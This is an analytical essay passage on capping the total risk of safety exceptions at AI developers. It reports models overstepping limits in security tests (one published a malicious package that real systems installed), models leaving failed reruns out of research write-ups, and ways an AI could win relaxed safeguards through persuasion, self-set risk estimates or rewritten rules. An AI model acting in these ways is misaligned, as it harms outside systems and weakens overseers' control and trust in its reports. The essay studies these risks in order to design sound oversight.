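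Behaviour matters as well as ability, and it can improve. Anthropic built a simulated copy of a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

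Suppose, with invented success rates, that an older model attempts an attack in 80 per cent of runs and succeeds in 10 per cent of those attempts, so it causes harm in 8 per cent of runs. A newer model attempts the attack in 30 per cent of runs and succeeds in 30 per cent of those attempts, so it causes harm in 9 per cent. The charge rises slightly even though the newer model attempts the attack much less often.

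Each entry should therefore name the model it covers and be suspended when a new model arrives, until somebody sets a new charge. Murray and colleagues' approach could speed this up because it links benchmark scores to risk, so an analyst can enter the new model's score. It stops helping once models solve the whole benchmark. In the illustrative register, the shortened evaluation in entry B makes this harder, because the missing three weeks of tests would have supplied the evidence for setting new charges for the other four entries.

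### Departures that nobody granted

A perfect register of granted exceptions would still have missed half of what went wrong in Anthropic's own security tests, in which a model tries to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic deliberately made an exception by running the models without the usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. This was reasonable if the practice environment was sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that such tests are safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

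The environment was open to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that had built it, knew this, and the prompts told the models that they had no internet access. In one test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. According to Anthropic's September account, the safeguards that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that the company found first. An entry for the missing safeguards would have carried a small charge because Anthropic would have wrongly assumed that the environment was cut off from the internet.

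Finding such departures means inspecting the systems themselves. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. It later found a fourth incident in transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

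Six runs in 141,000 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but developers repeat these tests often enough for it to matter. The register should therefore record how many runs each entry covers, because permission for one test can otherwise look the same as permission for 100,000.

Some departures come from outsiders. The Next Web also describes how contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview running without its biological classifiers. No owner would have entered that in a register. A developer can hold back part of its risk allowance for such cases, but it has little basis for choosing how much. It is probably more useful to check, before each risky activity, that the safeguards the approval relies on are working.

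### Whether a rough total is worse than none

One could therefore object that a developer should not add up the estimated risks at all. A manager who sees a total of 0.8 in 1,000 against a limit of 1 in 1,000 may feel safe, even though the true risk could be several times higher. The total also looks more scientific than the guesses behind it, and people may stop asking about what the register leaves out. Murray and colleagues' warning about their own figures supports this worry.

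But a developer that approves five exceptions is treating their combined risk as tolerable, even if it refuses to estimate the total because the charges are uncertain. Without an estimate, critics can't examine that judgement by asking, for example, why entry C has such a low charge.

The objection is more persuasive against using a rough total to justify granting an exception. Jackson and colleagues note that many current risk models may give only a lower bound, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A total above the limit is then fairly strong evidence of danger, but a total below it is weak evidence of safety. A developer's rules could therefore require it to refuse a request if even the bottom of the range exceeds the allowance. If the range straddles the allowance, as it does for the five entries, the developer would have to review all the open exceptions together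 before granting another. If the whole range lies below the allowance, the request would still have to pass an ordinary review on its merits.

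## When an AI system argues for the exceptions

Staff members owned all five exceptions in the register, but an AI system might also ask for relaxed safeguards. It might argue that its research would go faster with internet access, or that one slow check on its code duplicates another. If reviewers can find nothing wrong with any single argument, case-by-case review gives them no ground for refusing. An allowance for total risk does, because once it is used up, they can refuse further exceptions however good the arguments are.

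### How bad requests get through

Reviewers sometimes approve requests they should have refused, and the AI system making the requests chooses what to submit. If it submits many bad requests, the share of approvals that are mistakes will be much higher than the reviewers' error rate.

Suppose a system submits 100 requests that should all fail, and reviewers correctly reject 95 per cent of such requests. On average, five still pass. An allowance of two exceptions limits the harm to what two bad approvals can cause, but does not eliminate it. There is a 96 per cent chance that bad requests use up the whole allowance.

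The table gives the average number of bad requests that pass, for two error rates.

| Bad requests submitted | 5% error, no allowance | 5% error, allowance of two | 1% error, no allowance | 1% error, allowance of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

When there are few requests, better reviewers help more than an allowance does. But an AI system can write requests far faster than an engineer, and without an allowance the number of bad approvals grows in proportion to the number of requests.

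These averages assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. If all 100 requests rested on one mistaken belief that the reviewers shared, all 100 might pass review, but the allowance would still permit only two. A 5 per cent error rate may also be too low, since most of Anthropic's coding testers let a planted dangerous command through, although they had nothing at stake.

A system can select for reviewers' mistakes without intending harm or trying to exploit those mistakes. It will do so if developers train it to get its tasks done and it submits only the drafts most likely to pass.

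### Applicants who pay to apply

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) makes a version of this argument about drug regulation. In its example, companies know whether their drugs work, but the regulator does not. A trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5 per cent of ineffective drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect only $5 million back from a trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, it can expect $50 million, so it does. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of approved drugs are then ineffective, even though the trials are as accurate as before.

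A stricter test solves the problem in this example. If only 0.5 per cent of ineffective drugs pass, the expected return falls to $5 million and the bluffing stops. In general, a bad application does not pay when

chance of wrong approval × value of approval ≤ cost of applying

An AI system may need only a few seconds of computing to apply for an exception, so bad requests would remain worthwhile unless the chance of wrong approval were close to zero. An allowance works even if nothing deters the applicant. A developer could also limit how many requests the system may submit. If the limit is 20 and reviewers wrongly approve 5 per cent of bad requests, a system that submits 20 bad requests gets one approved on average, but honest requests have to compete for the same 20 places.

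Later work models the regulator's problem more realistically. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) stresses that a regulator sees only the companies that choose to apply, so their choices help determine its error rate. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) look for the approval threshold that best balances wrong approvals against wrong refusals when applicants respond to that threshold, and they check their model against public data on drug approvals.

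*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) allows applicants to stop collecting data whenever the results look good. Its scoring rule gives an ineffective drug at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching a score of *a*. A reward of *r* at that score therefore costs the regulator at most *r*/*a* on average for an ineffective drug. The regulator keeps the sum of these costs within the entry fee, which the paper calls the null-payout budget. With a fee of $10 million, the regulator could promise $100 million at a score of 20 and another $500 million at a score of 100, since each promise uses $5 million of the budget.

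The regulator doesn't need to know what the applicant wants, which would be an advantage with an AI system whose aims are uncertain. However, the guarantee covers only the average gain of an applicant who has paid the fee, and it requires that the data really come from the trial. An AI system that pays no fee and writes its own evidence meets neither condition.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection also distorts the risk estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high. If three options are all worth zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With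 30 options it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The disappointment shrinks when some options really are better than others, though less quickly than first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation, which raised their figure for the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values lie 1 apart.

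Reviewers of safety exceptions usually approve any request whose estimated risk is within a limit, rather than choosing the best of a set. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, argues that the same overvaluation occurs whenever someone accepts an option because its estimate exceeds a threshold. For exceptions, this means that approved requests are riskier than they look. Suppose every request adds a true risk of 2 in a million, and reviewers estimate it at 1, 2 or 3 in a million, equally often. If they approve only the requests they estimate at 1 in a million, they approve a third of them, and the register records each at half its true risk. An allowance of 10 in a million then admits ten exceptions that together add 20 in a million.

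A budget measured in risk is therefore subject to the same selection effect as the case-by-case reviews, even when the risk estimates are unbiased. A limit on the number of exceptions avoids this problem but, like the Shuttle's waiver totals, doesn't account for how serious each exception is.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with what people already know about such options. If requests typically add a risk of 2 in a million, and their true risks vary about as much as the estimates err, an estimate of 1 in a million should rise to roughly 1.5 in a million. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* doubted whether anyone knows the right starting assumption. It is harder to know when an AI system makes the requests, because a safety office's records of engineers' requests may be a poor guide to requests that the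 system picked for their chances of approval.

People do not seem to make such a correction on their own. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* describes four studies in which students and managers were overoptimistic about the options they chose. This pattern fits a failure to notice that people are more likely to choose an option when they overestimate it. The participants were not reviewing safety requests, and a trained reviewer might do better.

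### How well AI systems persuade

Reviewers will also make more mistakes if an AI system can persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the models moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Debaters who returned after eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, still trailed by 4.1 points.

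The models lost their lead over the debaters when the researchers limited them to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, about 55 words every 90 seconds. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Whether listeners felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. A safety office could therefore cap the length of requests and give reviewers time to check every claim.

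The listeners, however, were online survey participants with no duty to look for mistakes and no responsibility for the outcome, so the experiments do not show how often a safety reviewer would approve a bad request. There is weak evidence that knowledge helps, since the models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But both groups were members of the public, so this is not a comparison of experts with laypeople.

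An AI system's argument for an exception may be persuasive even if it is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that true arguments had no consistent persuasive advantage over false ones. They had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure what to believe, and the models could shift belief substantially in either direction. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories. A developer could include the same instruction, but would then be relying on the system it is trying to check to obey it. Unlike safety reviewers, the participants had no technical case to examine and none of the evidence a reviewer can demand.

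Covert persuasion has a much weaker record. In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) had some participants use a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 1 percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues infer that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) similarly argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared outside them.

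This is less reassuring for a safety office, because its reviewers have to read the requests, which puts them closer to the open conversation than to the covert campaign. But a 21-point shift in political opinion cannot be used as an error rate for technical review. The experiment also did not test whether a system could gradually influence engineers who work with it all day.

### Reports that left out the failed attempts

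More direct evidence comes from AI models that reported on their own research. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the gain from a recent human-designed method, after adjusting for training time, and that Fable's produced no improvement.

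Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance could make a useless method look good. This is an example of the optimizer's curse. By the figures above, the best of 30 equally useless runs would look about two standard deviations better than it is. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye add that the write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were, without stating anything directly untrue.

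A reviewer who checked only the sentences in such a report could find them all correct, because the omission shows only in the record of all the runs. For the same reason, a safety office should see the requests a system abandons as well as the ones it submits.

Neither model was asking anyone to relax a safeguard, and the researchers noticed the inflated results. The experiment therefore shows that models sometimes select flattering evidence, but not that reviewers would be misled by it. Owen and Bye also leave open how much of the models' cheating was deliberate.

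### Refusing without a rebuttal

It can be reasonable to turn down a request even when nobody can fault the argument for it, because a convincing argument is weak evidence if bad requests often come with one too. Suppose half of all requests are bad, and 80 per cent of the good ones come with a convincing argument. If only 5 per cent of the bad ones do, a request with a convincing argument is good 94 per cent of the time. If the system can argue convincingly for 60 per cent of the bad ones, the figure falls to 57 per cent, little more than the 50 per cent for all requests.

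An allowance accounts for this limit on what reviewers can learn from arguments. Once it is used up, reviewers can refuse the next request, or a cleverer version of it, without showing what is wrong with it. They can even admit that it may well be a good request. Under case-by-case review, they need a separate reason for each refusal, which gives an advantage to the side that can produce reasons faster.

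### What the requester must not control

This protection disappears if the AI system can change the budget's accounts. The system may be the cheapest source of risk estimates, but if it sets the charges for its own requests, it can win approval by underestimating the risk instead of arguing persuasively for an exception. If each charge is a tenth of the true risk, a budget of 10 in a million allows exceptions with a total risk of 100 in a million. Somebody else has to set the charges, much as a registry outside the purchasing agents' control identifies their actions. A second AI model is a doubtful substitute if it shares the first one's errors.

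The definition of an exception matters just as much, because a departure that staff treat as a routine interpretation of the rules uses none of the allowance, and neither does one that a rewritten rule now permits. If a system helps to interpret or draft the safety rules, the keepers of the register should record each change that permits something new and count it against the allowance as an exception. Some of these entries will be trivial, since rules also change for routine reasons, but without them the allowance would cover only what the requester agrees to call an exception.

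The system could also argue for a larger allowance. The developer then faces the original problem again, but may have fewer decisions to make. Suppose an authority accepts 5 per cent of bad proposals to raise the allowance. If it considers one bad proposal a year, the chance that it accepts at least one in ten years is 40 per cent. If it considers one a month, the chance is 99.8 per cent. An allowance therefore helps only if proposals to change it are much rarer than requests to use it. A limit that is raised whenever it is reached, like the US debt limit, gives little protection.

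### Good exceptions that the limit blocks

A fixed allowance also stops exceptions that deserve approval. Suppose ten good requests arrive along with the 100 bad ones, and the reviewers approve eight of the good and five of the bad. If the allowance permits only two of these thirteen, chosen at random, then on average 1.2 good exceptions and 0.8 bad ones go ahead. The developer avoids about four bad exceptions but loses almost seven good ones. The allowance is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from a bad exception is more than 1.6 times the benefit of a good one.

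A stronger form of the objection is that, as long as harms and benefits simply add up, a limit between zero and thirteen is never the best choice for a known mix of requests. If bad exceptions are harmful enough to justify the limit, the thirteen approvals do more harm than good as a group, and allowing none would be better than allowing two. If they are less harmful, the developer should approve all thirteen.

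The best argument for an allowance is that the developer does not know the mix of good and bad requests, because the requester controls it. If there are 20 bad requests, the reviewers would approve about one of them alongside the eight good ones, and refusing everything would be wasteful. If there are 1,000, they would approve about 50. An allowance of two exceptions keeps a little of the benefit in the first case and limits the damage in the second. It also makes sense when harm grows faster than the number of exceptions, as it does when several of them weaken the same defence.

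If good requests keep running into the limit, a separate and slower authority, such as the developer's board, can raise it. The authority should be separate so that the people who hear the system's arguments every day do not decide how many exceptions it may have. It should also take advice from people who have not relied on the system for their facts, because otherwise the system could still influence the decision through its advisers.

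Delay may weaken the effect of a persuasive argument. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants again after five to ten months, the AI models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, so waiting may achieve little if the system can keep arguing for the exception in the meantime. Delay might also make a good exception much less useful by the time the board approves it. A developer can reduce this loss by letting changes go ahead at once if someone other than the system confirms that they only strengthen the safeguards.
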